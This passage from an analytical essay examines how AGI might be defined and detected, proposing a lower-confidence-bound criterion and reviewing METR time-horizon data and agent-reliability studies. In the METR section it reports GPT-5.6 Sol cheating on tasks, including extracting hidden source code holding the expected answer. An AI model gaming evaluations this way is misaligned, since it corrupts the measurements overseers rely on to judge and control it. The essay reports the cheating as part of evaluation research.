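Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the historians would be dating a change in the economy. Suppose two countries had the same model, and one reorganised its industries around it while the other banned it. By a definition based on effects, the model would be AGI in only one of them. But this answer doesn't help with definitions based on ability, because researchers in 2060 could run the old model on better tests and learn what it had been able to do all along.

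AI that automates AI research poses a more serious problem for the essay, because no earlier technology could design its own replacement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says that AI able to do this "would be a major development in the history of technology", but adds that the company's own systems can't yet do it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such a process might cause sudden effects, and they want early warning of it. But they point out that definitions of AGI don't measure it, and that AGI and this process could each come without the other.

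Toner (2026) similarly advises anyone who expects AI to bring a sudden change of phase to name the specific milestone that would trigger it, such as fully automated AI research, and explain why. Even fully automated AI research might not have a clear date. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay from early 2026, says that the automation of AI research is probably the most important development of the coming year, but that it is unlikely to happen as a single recognisable event and will take place mostly out of public view.

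### The predictions in 2026

A year and a half is too short to test a prediction about decades, but it provides some evidence about whether AGI will be obvious. When OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, Greg Brockman said he personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide, according to Axios in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The first atomic explosion, by contrast, was unmistakable. The uncertainty about Astra fits the essay's prediction, but it is also what we would expect if Astra isn't AGI.

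Software is a better test, because AI has taken over so much of the coding. In a September 2026 note, Narayanan recalled that a year earlier many people had expected output to soar and engineers to become obsolete once AI could write nearly all code. Many companies had since more or less reached that point, he wrote, but they still needed engineers and were releasing software only moderately faster. The benefit to users remained unclear.

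This is evidence against a sudden effect from automating one large task, but writing code is only part of an engineer's job. Todd's argument for a natural threshold is about AI that can do all of a job, and AI cannot yet do all of a software engineer's. Narayanan makes the still untested prediction that even automating every task in most cognitive jobs would not cause a sudden change, because people would still do the work between tasks, which nobody can specify precisely.

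The acceleration at Anthropic is harder to reconcile with the essay's account. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic commissioned METR's estimate of a doubled pace, which came out shortly before a planned sale of shares. If the estimate is right, the bottlenecks that Narayanan and Kapoor described did not prevent a large speed-up within about a year, though the two had doubted only that AI could speed up research without limit. The finding also immediately led Anthropic to amend its prospectus. But it concerned the pace of research, which Narayanan and Kapoor had said to watch, and not AGI.

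Narayanan now states the exception more prominently. In his July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the view of AI as normal technology "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as one from AI that improves itself. That condition alone would make the view almost impossible to refute, because any discontinuity could count as the exception. The condition is more useful when he names the exception in advance, as he did in September by identifying a closed loop of self-improvement as the point where human control could fail.

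Estimates of how close that loop is vary widely. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Naam calculated that the feedback would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, whereas the rough calibration by Cunningham and colleagues implies a factor of less than 2. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation that will try to measure progress towards the loop. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents produced. The researchers plan to repeat the tests with newer models, because they think AI is improving much faster at work that is easy to check than at open-ended research.

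## The view that AGI arrives as success becomes likelier and better measured

Majumdar's breadth condition includes a pass mark and a share of tasks that the system may fail, but no standard of evidence. Another view of AGI includes one. On this view, ability rises continuously and no point on the scale is special, but "AGI" becomes the right word for a system when it is highly likely to succeed at human tasks and people have tested it enough that the error bar around its success rate rules out much lower rates.

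No well-known author seems to have set out the whole view, but several have stated parts of it. Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, comes closest. At a Google conference in May 2025, he said that AGI would have to be "much more consistent across the board than it is today" and that it should take a team of experts a couple of months "to find a hole in it", VentureBeat reported. In an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he also suggested a "brute force test" of tens of thousands of cognitive tasks, according to the blog summary *Timeline for AGI* (2025). Neither remark includes a pass mark. For the rest of the view, we can take the continuous scale from Ngo's *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, the formula for breadth from Majumdar and the error bars from statisticians who work on AI tests.

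### A pass mark for the lower bound

Put together, these parts give a criterion. Let D be the task distribution, q the pass mark and g the required breadth. A system qualifies as AGI if

P(L(τ) ≥ q) ≥ g

Here τ is a task drawn at random from D, and L(τ) is the lower bound on the system's success probability on that task. The lower bound must be at least q on tasks that make up at least a share g of D. Majumdar's condition has the same form but uses the system's true performance, which nobody can observe directly.

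If the pass mark on a task is 80% and the lower end of a system's error bar must reach it, a system that succeeds in 34 of 40 attempts fails. Its observed rate is 85%, but its error bar runs from about 71% to 93%. A system that succeeds in 1,640 of 2,000 attempts passes with a lower observed rate of 82%, because the larger number of attempts narrows its error bar to between about 80.3% and 83.6%.

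These figures use the Wilson interval, a standard formula for the error bar on a success rate. With that formula, the number of attempts needed to pass is about

n = 3.84 × q(1 − q) / (p − q)²

where p is the observed success rate. For a pass mark of 80%:

| Observed success rate | Attempts needed |
|---|---|
| 81% | about 6,100 |
| 82% | about 1,500 |
| 85% | about 250 |
| 90% | about 60 |

A system far above the pass mark therefore needs little testing, which is one way that higher success makes greater certainty easier to reach. If a developer raises a system's success rate from 82% to 90%, the evidence needed falls by a factor of 25, so a test that was too small for the old system may be large enough for the new one.

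A system close to the required success rate may need more attempts than the table suggests. One with a true rate of 85% would pass a test of 250 attempts only about half the time, because its observed rate would often be slightly lower. It would need about 470 attempts to have an 80% chance of passing.

The criterion also has the odd consequence that the same model could count as AGI by the results of a laboratory that tries it 2,000 times, but not by those of one that tries it 40 times. It makes more sense to say that a system's true success rates determine whether it is AGI, while the lower bound determines when people are entitled to call it AGI. Similarly, a drug that works cures people before its clinical trial ends, but regulators wait for the trial before they let a company advertise it.

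### Why the error bar narrows near 100%

Error bars can also narrow without extra testing. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) set out the statistics for AI tests at a time when researchers usually printed the highest score in bold without checking whether chance could explain its lead. For pass-or-fail tasks, the error bar extends about two standard errors on each side of the observed success rate. The standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), measures how much that rate would vary from one test to another.

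The product p(1 − p), where p is the probability of success, is largest when p is 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. With 100 attempts, the standard error is therefore 5 percentage points for a system that succeeds half the time and about 1 point for one that succeeds 99% of the time.

If every test has 100 attempts, the error bar shrinks to a fifth of its width as the success rate rises from 50% to 99%. But it widens as the rate rises from 1% to 50%. So unless testers also collect more data, error bars shrink as AI approaches AGI only once the success rate passes 50%.

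Whether the bar shrinks even there depends on how people measure success. Statisticians often use log-odds, the natural logarithm of the number of successes per failure. A success rate of 50% means one success per failure, so its log-odds are 0. At 99% there are 99 successes per failure, and the log-odds are about 4.6. On this scale the standard error is approximately 1/√(np(1 − p)), which grows as p approaches 100%. For 100 attempts:

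| Success rate | Standard error in percentage points | Log-odds | Standard error in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 4.0 | 1.4 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 3.0 | 2.2 | 0.33 |
| 99% | 1.0 | 4.6 | 1.0 |

Testers can tell that a very reliable system rarely fails, but not exactly how rarely, because a test produces hardly any failures to count. A system with a true success rate of 99% will fail about once in 100 attempts on average, but it could easily fail three times or not at all.

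This matters whenever a job has many steps. A system that succeeds in 99 of 100 attempts has an error bar from about 95% to 99.8%, which looks narrow. But if a job requires 50 such steps, with independent errors and no chance to correct them, the chance of finishing it could be from about 6% to 91%. Percentage points are a reasonable scale for someone who will use the system once and can check the result, but log-odds are better for someone who will rely on it thousands of times or give it long projects, and most claims about AGI include work of that kind.

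### The cost of proof

VentureBeat quotes Karpathy as saying that, in building reliable systems, a demonstration that works 90% of the time is only "the first nine", and each further nine (99%, 99.9% and so on) takes the same amount of work. Log-odds suit this description because each additional nine raises them by about 2.3.

Proving each nine is another matter. Suppose a system has never failed a test. If its true success rate were 99%, the chance of n successes in a row would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at 299 attempts. So after 299 successes and no failures, testers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is at least 99%. The same calculation gives the following figures:

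| Success rate to prove | Attempts needed with no failures |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 |

If Karpathy is right, each additional nine of reliability (going from 99% to 99.9%, for example) takes the same amount of engineering work, while the number of trials needed to verify it grows tenfold. At some point, checking that a system is reliable would take more resources than making it reliable.

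The figures in the table are also the most favourable ones. They allow a 5% risk of error in one direction only. An ordinary 95% error bar splits that risk between its two ends, so showing 99% takes nearly 370 attempts instead of 299. If the system fails once, showing 99% takes about 470 attempts even under the more lenient one-sided rule. Good systems will often fail such a test. One with a true success rate of 99.5%, which makes half as many errors as the standard allows, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 attempts without a failure.

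Long tasks make this harder. Running 299 month-long projects one after another would take about 25 years. Developers can run many copies of a system at once, but somebody still has to judge 299 finished projects, and a project that takes a person a month may take days to check properly.

Some industries set standards too strict to confirm in practice by testing alone. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) cites the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Confirming this with 95% confidence would take about three billion hours without such an error, or about 340 years of nonstop flying by 1,000 aircraft. The regulator also sets design rules, such as requiring flight-critical software to respond identically to identical inputs. Current language models often don't, so a very high pass mark for AGI would require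 a different kind of assurance, perhaps from understanding how the system works.

### When the usual error bar is wrong

The usual formula often gives error bars that are too narrow for small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object to it because it relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. A small test has too few results for this to be a safe approximation.

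The formula fails worst at the ends of the scale. If a system gets every question right, the standard error is zero and the error bar has no width, "incorrectly suggesting certainty". A system that completed three tasks out of three would then meet any pass mark, even 100%, whereas the Wilson interval puts the lower bound on its success rate at about 44%. Bowyer and colleagues show the problem in real data from a 20-question test of tool use, where some of the usual error bars had no width and others extended above 100%.

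They also simulated tests of different sizes for systems whose true success rates they knew. The usual 95% error bars contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time on tests with 100 questions, and even less often on smaller tests. They recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, which starts from a prior belief about the success rate and updates it with each result. Both gave error bars of about the right width at every test size they tried, as long as the questions were independent.

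The Bayesian method also fits this view of AGI, because it gives a credence that the system meets the pass mark. Someone who considered every success rate equally likely before the test should be about 74% sure that the true rate is at least 80% after 34 successes in 40 attempts, and about 99% sure after 1,640 successes in 2,000. However, the prior matters when data are scarce, and a developer confident in its own system could choose a favourable one, so Bowyer and colleagues use the neutral prior.

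### Many runs of few tasks

All these calculations assume independent attempts. When the claim is about one task, the right evidence comes from running that task many times. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how engineers already check their software this way, running an AI agent on a fixed task, typically 10 to 50 times, and requiring its success rate to reach a threshold. The guide sets the threshold at 80% for a task that should succeed 90% of the time, to allow for bad luck, and at 100% for a safety-critical task.

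Under this practice, a system can pass when its results are uncertain, whereas the criterion for AGI counts that uncertainty against it. An agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 runs passes the engineers' check, but the lower bound on its success rate is about 49%. Even 50 successes in 50 runs put the lower bound at no more than about 93%. The check is sensible for engineers who want to notice when an update has broken something, but passing it would be weak support for a public claim, partly because it covers only one task.

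Supporting a claim about a whole task distribution requires many different tasks. Miller treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions. The score then varies because another set of questions might have been easier or harder, and because the same system might answer the same question differently on another occasion. Repeating the questions reduces only the variation in the answers.

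In Miller's example, the chance of success differs from question to question and is spread evenly between 0% and 100%. The choice of questions contributes a third of the variance (the square of the standard error), and variation in the answers to each question contributes the rest. If testers ask each question K times, the variance falls to (1 + 2/K)/3 of its original value. Asking twice cuts it by a third and asking six times cuts it by five ninths, but repetition can never cut it by more than two thirds.

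For a test of 100 such questions, the standard error is 5 percentage points with one attempt per question, and more attempts never bring it below about 2.9. If the testers ran each question 1,000 times and treated the results as 100,000 independent attempts, they would get a standard error of 0.16 points, which would make their error bar about 18 times too narrow.

Different questions can also be too closely related to count as independent. Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and a system that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. Miller groups such questions into clusters when he calculates the standard error. On one reading test, this raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The test therefore provided about as much information as one with a ninth as many independent questions.

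Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much this matters by testing a small mathematics model on school word problems generated from templates, each of which produces many versions of one problem. When the 100 problems in a test came from 100 different templates, the score typically varied by 2.7 points from one test to another, compared with 9.2 points when they came from only 10 templates. The usual error bars stayed about the same width, so with 10 templates the nominal 95% bars contained the true score only about half the time.

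A formula from survey research explains most of the change. If each source supplies m problems, the standard error grows by a factor of

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the share of the variation that comes from differences between sources. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 for the templates. With 10 problems per template, the factor is about 2.8, so 100 problems are worth only about 13 independent ones.

The same formula can reverse the result of the earlier example of 1,640 successes in 2,000 attempts. Suppose the attempts were 100 runs of each of 20 tasks, and the claim is about average success across D. If half the variation comes from differences between tasks, the 2,000 attempts give only as much information as about 40 independent ones. The error bar widens to about 67% to 91%, so the system no longer meets the 80% pass mark.

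The effect is smaller when tasks from the same source differ more. The 500 programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified all come from 12 software projects. Qiu found that, for a typical AI system, differences between the projects accounted for only about 3% of the variation in results. Even so, 40 tasks from two projects gave only about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random from the whole set.

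If a test has too few sources, testers can't discover the problem from its results. Qiu tried a common remedy, estimating the error bar by repeatedly redrawing whole projects from the test data. When all 40 programming tasks came from one project, the bars never contained the true score, because there were no other projects to draw. When he instead estimated ρ from earlier systems' results and widened the bars accordingly, they contained the true score close to 95% of the time. But this works only if earlier results cover the relevant sources. If nobody has tested AI on managing a building site, programming results won't show how much performance there would differ.

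The measured breadth, which must reach the required breadth g, needs its own error bar for the same reason. If testers draw 100 tasks at random from D and the system meets the pass mark on 95 of them, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 89% to 98%, however many times they ran each task. To claim that the system meets the mark on at least 95% of D, they would need more tasks or a better result.

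### The choices that remain

Aguilera Briones complains that when people define AGI as beating humans at most tasks, they leave out the list of tasks, the rule for combining results and the condition for success. Whoever makes the claim then supplies them. The criterion here answers that complaint by requiring all of them in writing, along with a confidence level, before the test. It turns a vague line into a stated standard of evidence. But somebody still has to choose q, g, D and the confidence level, and the choices can decide the verdict. Consider an imaginary system:

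| Kind of task | Weight in D | Lower bound of success |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 40% | 93% |
| Writing code | 30% | 84% |
| Analysing data | 20% | 71% |
| Running long projects | 10% | 35% |

With q at 80%, the system meets the pass mark on 70% of D, so it isn't AGI if g is 90%. Lowering q to 70% would add data analysis to the tasks it passes and make it AGI without any change in the system. Moving enough weight from the last two kinds of task to the first would also make it AGI.

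Publishing a number instead of a verdict would reduce the arbitrariness. Majumdar defines a measure that fixes the required breadth and reports the highest pass mark the system reaches across that breadth. Applied to the lower bounds in the table, with g at 90%, the measure gives 71%. People who prefer different pass marks could all use that figure, though they would still have to agree on g and D. The figure would rise gradually as systems improved.

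Precision can't make up for a bad choice of D. A system that answers 9,700 of 10,000 multiple-choice questions correctly has an error bar of about a third of a percentage point on either side, but the test doesn't measure whether it can run a project. Small changes in wording can matter too. Rabanser and colleagues recommend checking that an agent does equally well with "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan", since real customers will use both. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds that rankings of agents can depend on the mix of easy and hard tasks, on who or what judges the answers, and on how testers set aside questions for the final test. The error bar for a simple success rate doesn't account for any of these effects.

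A system that almost always fails also has a narrow error bar, because p(1 − p) is the same for 1% and 99%. One of Rabanser and colleagues' measures of consistency, (2p − 1)² averaged over all tasks, has the same symmetry. It is 1 for a system that always succeeds and for one that always fails, and 0 for one that succeeds half the time. They designed it to measure repeatability separately from ability. For AGI, a narrow bar matters only if it is also high enough, so the criterion uses the lower bound rather than the width.

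Developers can also pass the test by trying repeatedly. A version with a true success rate of exactly 80% has about a 2.5% chance of a lower bound above 80%. If a company tests 20 such versions and announces the best result, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Learning from the test tasks can also raise a system's score above its true success rate. Majumdar quotes a bound of √(2I/n) on the average excess, where n is the number of tasks and I is the amount of information the system has kept about them. With 2,000 tasks and only about 14 bits of information, the bound allows an excess of up to 10 points. The actual excess may be smaller, but at that limit a system scoring 82% would have a true rate of 72%. Testers can prevent both problems by fixing the number of attempts in advance and using new tasks for the final test.

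A fixed pass mark of 80% requires more than human ability on a task where skilled people succeed only 60% of the time, but it is below the human level on a task that people almost never fail. A better rule might require the system to match the human success rate on each task, but the human rate also needs an error bar. Miller gives the standard error of the difference between two independent scores as the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors.

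Suppose 32 of 40 people succeed at a task, while the system succeeds in 1,640 of 2,000 independent attempts. The system is 2 points ahead, but the error bar on that difference is about plus or minus 12 or 13 points, nearly all of it because so few people were tested. Another million runs of the system would hardly narrow it. It would help to give people and machines the same questions, because some of the luck in the choice of questions then cancels out. Miller finds that this cuts the variance by a third compared with using separate questions, in an example where the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.5 and the answers themselves don't vary. To narrow the error bar further, testers would have to recruit more people, which is expensive when the task takes a month.

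Hassabis's search for holes could catch some weaknesses that these statistics miss. Random sampling from D can't reveal a weakness on tasks that D leaves out, but experts can try anything they think of. A system could meet the criterion with g at 95% and still have a hole that experts find in an afternoon. However, because they would choose tasks they expect the system to fail, their results wouldn't show how often it fails in ordinary use.

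## Whether success rates have risen and error bars have shrunk

If AGI arrives the way this view describes, AI should be succeeding at human tasks more often, and testers should be growing more certain of the success rate. METR's time-horizon measurements are a good place to look for both trends, because they cover models released since 2019 and most come with a 95% error bar.

### How METR measures a time horizon

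METR pays skilled professionals to do software tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. When it has no reliable timing, it uses an estimate. The version of the test released in January 2026 has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people from a second to more than 20 hours. An AI agent attempts each task several times, and METR marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.

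Success tends to fall as tasks get longer, so METR fits a curve for each model. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives a formula equivalent to this one:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the predicted success rate on a task that takes people time t. The 50% horizon, h, is the task time at which p is one half, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the odds of success are h to t. A model with a one-hour horizon then has even odds on a one-hour task and odds of four to one, or 80%, on a 15-minute task. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, an essay by a critic of another explanation of the curve, compares this to chess ratings, treating each task as an opponent whose strength is its length.

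The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long a task takes people, and agents usually finish several times faster. An agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

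### From minutes to hours

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), who introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which added tasks and re-tested many of the models, put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days. The 50% horizon rose more than 270-fold, from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026.

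In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake that had made its curves too shallow. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, a small change compared with the overall rise in horizons.

The error bars followed a different trend. Horizons grow by multiplication, so the fairest way to compare error bars is to divide each upper bound by its lower bound. The figures up to Claude Opus 4.5 are from January, before the correction.

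| Model | 50% horizon | 95% error bar | Top divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 4.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes | 3.3 |
| o3 (2025) | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026), cheating counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 8 |
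| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating attempts left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 877 |

The ratio for Mythos Preview was about 6.5, so the error bars narrowed between GPT-4 and o3 and have widened since. Even on the more favourable scoring, the error bar for GPT-5.6 Sol spans a ratio of 8, which is three doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the pace since 2023.

However, the view that AGI arrives with better evidence depends on the lower bound on models' 50% horizons, which has kept rising. It was 1.6 minutes for GPT-4, 74 minutes for o3, nearly three hours for Opus 4.5 and five hours for GPT-5.6 Sol with cheating counted as failure. METR is less sure than before exactly how long the best models' horizons are, but it can be much surer that they are longer than a few minutes.

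### Why the error bars widened

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, testers need tasks both shorter and longer than that length, including many that the model fails. Few tasks remain that the best models fail. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and none takes more than 30 hours. For a time, even the middle of the range had few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counted just 14 tasks of between one and four hours, the range that mattered most in 2025.

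A few tasks can greatly change a model's measured time horizon. When METR excluded the public tasks, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from a handful of AI research tasks, including one that Opus 4.6 always passed and its predecessor never did. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks.

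The lengths of the tasks are also uncertain. METR had human timings for only five of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the others. It calculates that 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length, and 80% of individual timings within a factor of three. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that METR's data gave 18 hours for the easy version of a task and 10 hours for the hard version.

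Noise of this kind makes the estimate less precise and also tends to inflate it. The tasks with the longest recorded times probably include many whose times are too high, just as the top scorers in an exam include some who were lucky. A model that passes these tasks gets credit for more human work than it has matched. One rough correction reduces the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%. The published error bars don't include this uncertainty.

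Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues more broadly that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people. METR partly agrees. The people it timed lacked the background knowledge an employee would have, so METR thinks its times probably overstate how long an expert would need. In a January 2026 note for METR, one of the method's main authors wrote that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

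The widest gap came from a dispute over what counts as success. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had run in its standard harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its 50% horizon is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. If METR discards those attempts, the estimate is 71 hours, but several of the most informative long tasks have no data.

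The error bar under the usual rule runs from 5 to 40 hours and contains neither of the other two estimates. It shows how much the result might vary with other tasks and attempts, but the three estimates differ because they use different rules, and more attempts wouldn't settle which rule to use. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

### The half-life model

All these figures are for a 50% success rate, which is too low for most work. Estimating horizons at higher rates requires a theory of why success falls as tasks get longer. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed the simplest theory, that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute a task would take a human. Under this theory, an agent's success rate halves each time the task lengthens by a fixed amount, and this half-life is the agent's 50% horizon.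 Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that succeeds 80% of the time at one-hour tasks would succeed 64% of the time at two-hour ones.

The horizon at any success rate p is then h × ln(p)/ln(0.5). For Claude Opus 4.5, whose 50% horizon METR first put at 4 hours 49 minutes, the model predicts:

| Success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Predicted horizon |
|---|---|---|
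| 80% | 0.32 | 93 minutes |
| 90% | 0.15 | 44 minutes |
| 99% | 1/69 | 4 minutes |
| 99.9% | 1/693 | 25 seconds |

METR reported an 80% horizon of 27 minutes for Opus 4.5, about 0.09 of its 50% horizon instead of the 0.32 that a constant failure rate implies. At a constant failure rate, an agent that succeeds at 80% of 27-minute tasks would succeed at only about 9% of tasks lasting 4 hours 49 minutes, but Opus 4.5's success rate at that length is 50% on METR's curve. A single half-life therefore cannot describe its performance on both short and long tasks, because it does worse on short tasks than its results on long ones would suggest.

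One possible reason is that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a curve that allows the failure rate to change, and found that it fell for every model and fell faster for humans. This convinced Ord, who dropped the assumption of a constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). Opus 4.5 still puzzled him, because he had expected its failure rate to fall unusually steeply, which would have explained the gap between its two horizons, but Hamilton's estimate for it was much like those for other models.

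Another reason could be that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on 45% of tasks and 32 hours on the other 55%. Its failure rate stays constant during each task, but its overall 50% horizon would be about 4.5 hours and its 80% horizon about 25 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. The agent soon fails enough of the harder tasks to bring its overall success rate below 80%, but it keeps succeeding at most of the easier ones, so the rate takes hours to fall to 50%.

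GPT-5 always passed a third of tasks and always failed another third, which suggests that differences between tasks are large. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) also cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian (2026) that all of a model's attempts at a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. Zhao proves that a mixture of constant failure rates can produce METR's curve whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. Failure rates that rise during a task can also produce it. Hamilton's curve therefore doesn't show what happens within any one task.

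Repeated attempts can help distinguish these explanations. If the failure rate is constant within each task, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as hard as succeeding once at a two-hour task. This holds even if tasks have different half-lives, provided the mix of half-lives is the same at every task length. If agents became less likely to fail as they went on, two successes at one hour would be at least as hard as one at two hours. For the five leading models in METR's original data, Zhao found that two successes at one hour were typically only as hard as one at about 1.3 hours, which suggests that failure becomes more likely later in a task.

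The result is fragile, because when Zhao used only the tasks in METR's newer data that people had been timed on, he could no longer rule out a constant failure rate for any of the ten leading models. Even the original result could mean only that difficulty for AI grows faster than the time a human needs. A more direct test is to vary the length of one kind of task. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) did this in 10,664 runs and found that a constant chance of failure per step gave the best fit in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success held up until a critical length and then dropped. Ord's original model may well hold within one kind of task but not across a mixture.

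Part of the mismatch also comes from the way METR fits its curve. Under this method, a strong model should almost never fail a very short task, so a few such failures flatten the whole curve. To measure the effect, METR changed every Opus 4.6 failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success. The 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. The 80% horizon thus rose from about a tenth of the 50% horizon to more than a fifth.

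### What nobody knows about 99%

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. It says measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could ruin the result. Without a direct measurement, any estimate depends on the curve chosen. For Opus 4.5, assuming a constant failure rate gives a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes. The type of curve METR uses, drawn through the two horizons it reported, gives about 7 seconds.

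The estimated 99% horizon depends heavily on which curve is used. Ord notes that Hamilton's curve puts it at a twentieth of METR's estimate, although the two curves fit the data about equally well. They nearly agree at middling success rates, where there is plenty of data, but diverge at the high rates that much useful work requires.

Even an 80% success rate is ambiguous in a way the error bars don't show. It could mean the rate on a task of typical difficulty for its length, or on a task drawn at random from all those of that length. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss finds that this choice changes the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten. The rate on a random task is more useful to an employer who can't tell in advance which tasks will be hard for a model.

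### Whether agents have become more reliable

A higher average success rate doesn't show whether an agent will do the same job equally well tomorrow. To test this, Rabanser and colleagues gave two sets of tasks to 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. One set had 165 general problems that involved searching the web and handling files. The other had 26 customer-service requests, such as changing a flight, that remained after 24 with errors were removed. Each model tried every task five times, and again with reworded instructions, faulty tools and changed data formats.

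Over those two years accuracy rose much faster than reliability, which Rabanser and colleagues scored by combining consistency, robustness and predictability. Reliability improved moderately in customer service and barely at all on the general problems. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt, and small models were frequently at least as consistent as large ones. The researchers suggest that large models' results vary more because they have more ways to tackle a problem.

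Models can make real progress while their consistency scores stay low. The measure treats constant failure and constant success alike, so if a new model raised the success rate on every task from 20% to 80%, the score would stay at 0.36. Consistency can even fall when a model starts to succeed occasionally at tasks it always failed before. The measure also overstates the consistency of erratic agents because it uses only five attempts. An agent that succeeded half the time would score 0.2 on average, although the true value is zero.

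Predictability improved more. Calibration, the match between an agent's stated confidence and its success rate, rose noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. But an agent that gives every answer 70% confidence and gets 70% right is perfectly calibrated, and its user still can't tell which answers to check. Agents got better at giving higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones in customer service, but not on the general problems, where some of the newest models got worse.

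Two sets of tasks, with one harness for each, are a narrow basis for a claim about all AI agents. With 26 tasks and a success rate of 70%, the error bar is about 18 percentage points on either side. Still, the results are evidence against assuming that an agent becomes dependable simply because its average improves. A success rate also counts all failures equally. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* points out that most agent failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic, so an agent could fail less often and still do more damage.

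### The march of nines and driverless cars

Ord's original model implies something like Karpathy's "march of nines", in which each further nine of reliability takes the same amount of work. If the failure rate is constant within a task, requiring one more nine cuts the horizon to about a tenth. If the 50% horizon also keeps doubling at a steady pace, recovering that length takes about 3.3 doublings. Each nine would then take about two years at one doubling every seven months, or about 14 months at the pace since 2023.

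But even if each nine takes the same time, it may take more effort than the last, because AI companies have been adding staff and computing power. METR's data also stop short of the first nine, 90% reliability. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon doubled every 213 days and the 50% horizon every 212, which supports steady progress only up to 80%.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compares software with other areas, including self-driving, where the large number of trials makes success rates easier to measure. Waymo announced in July 2025 that its cars had covered 100 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Even that distance provides little evidence about the rarest failures. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have about a 30% chance of covering that distance without a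 death. Showing with 95% confidence that the cars were safer would take roughly 250 million miles without a death.

More common crashes are much easier to judge. Suppose human drivers would have had 100 crashes of some less serious kind over a certain distance, and the driverless cars had 10. The error bar on those 10 runs from about 5 to 18. The top is nearly four times the bottom, so the bar is almost as wide in proportion as METR's error bar for Opus 4.5. But width matters most when an error bar might include the pass mark, and all of this one is far below 100, so nobody could reasonably doubt that the cars crash less.

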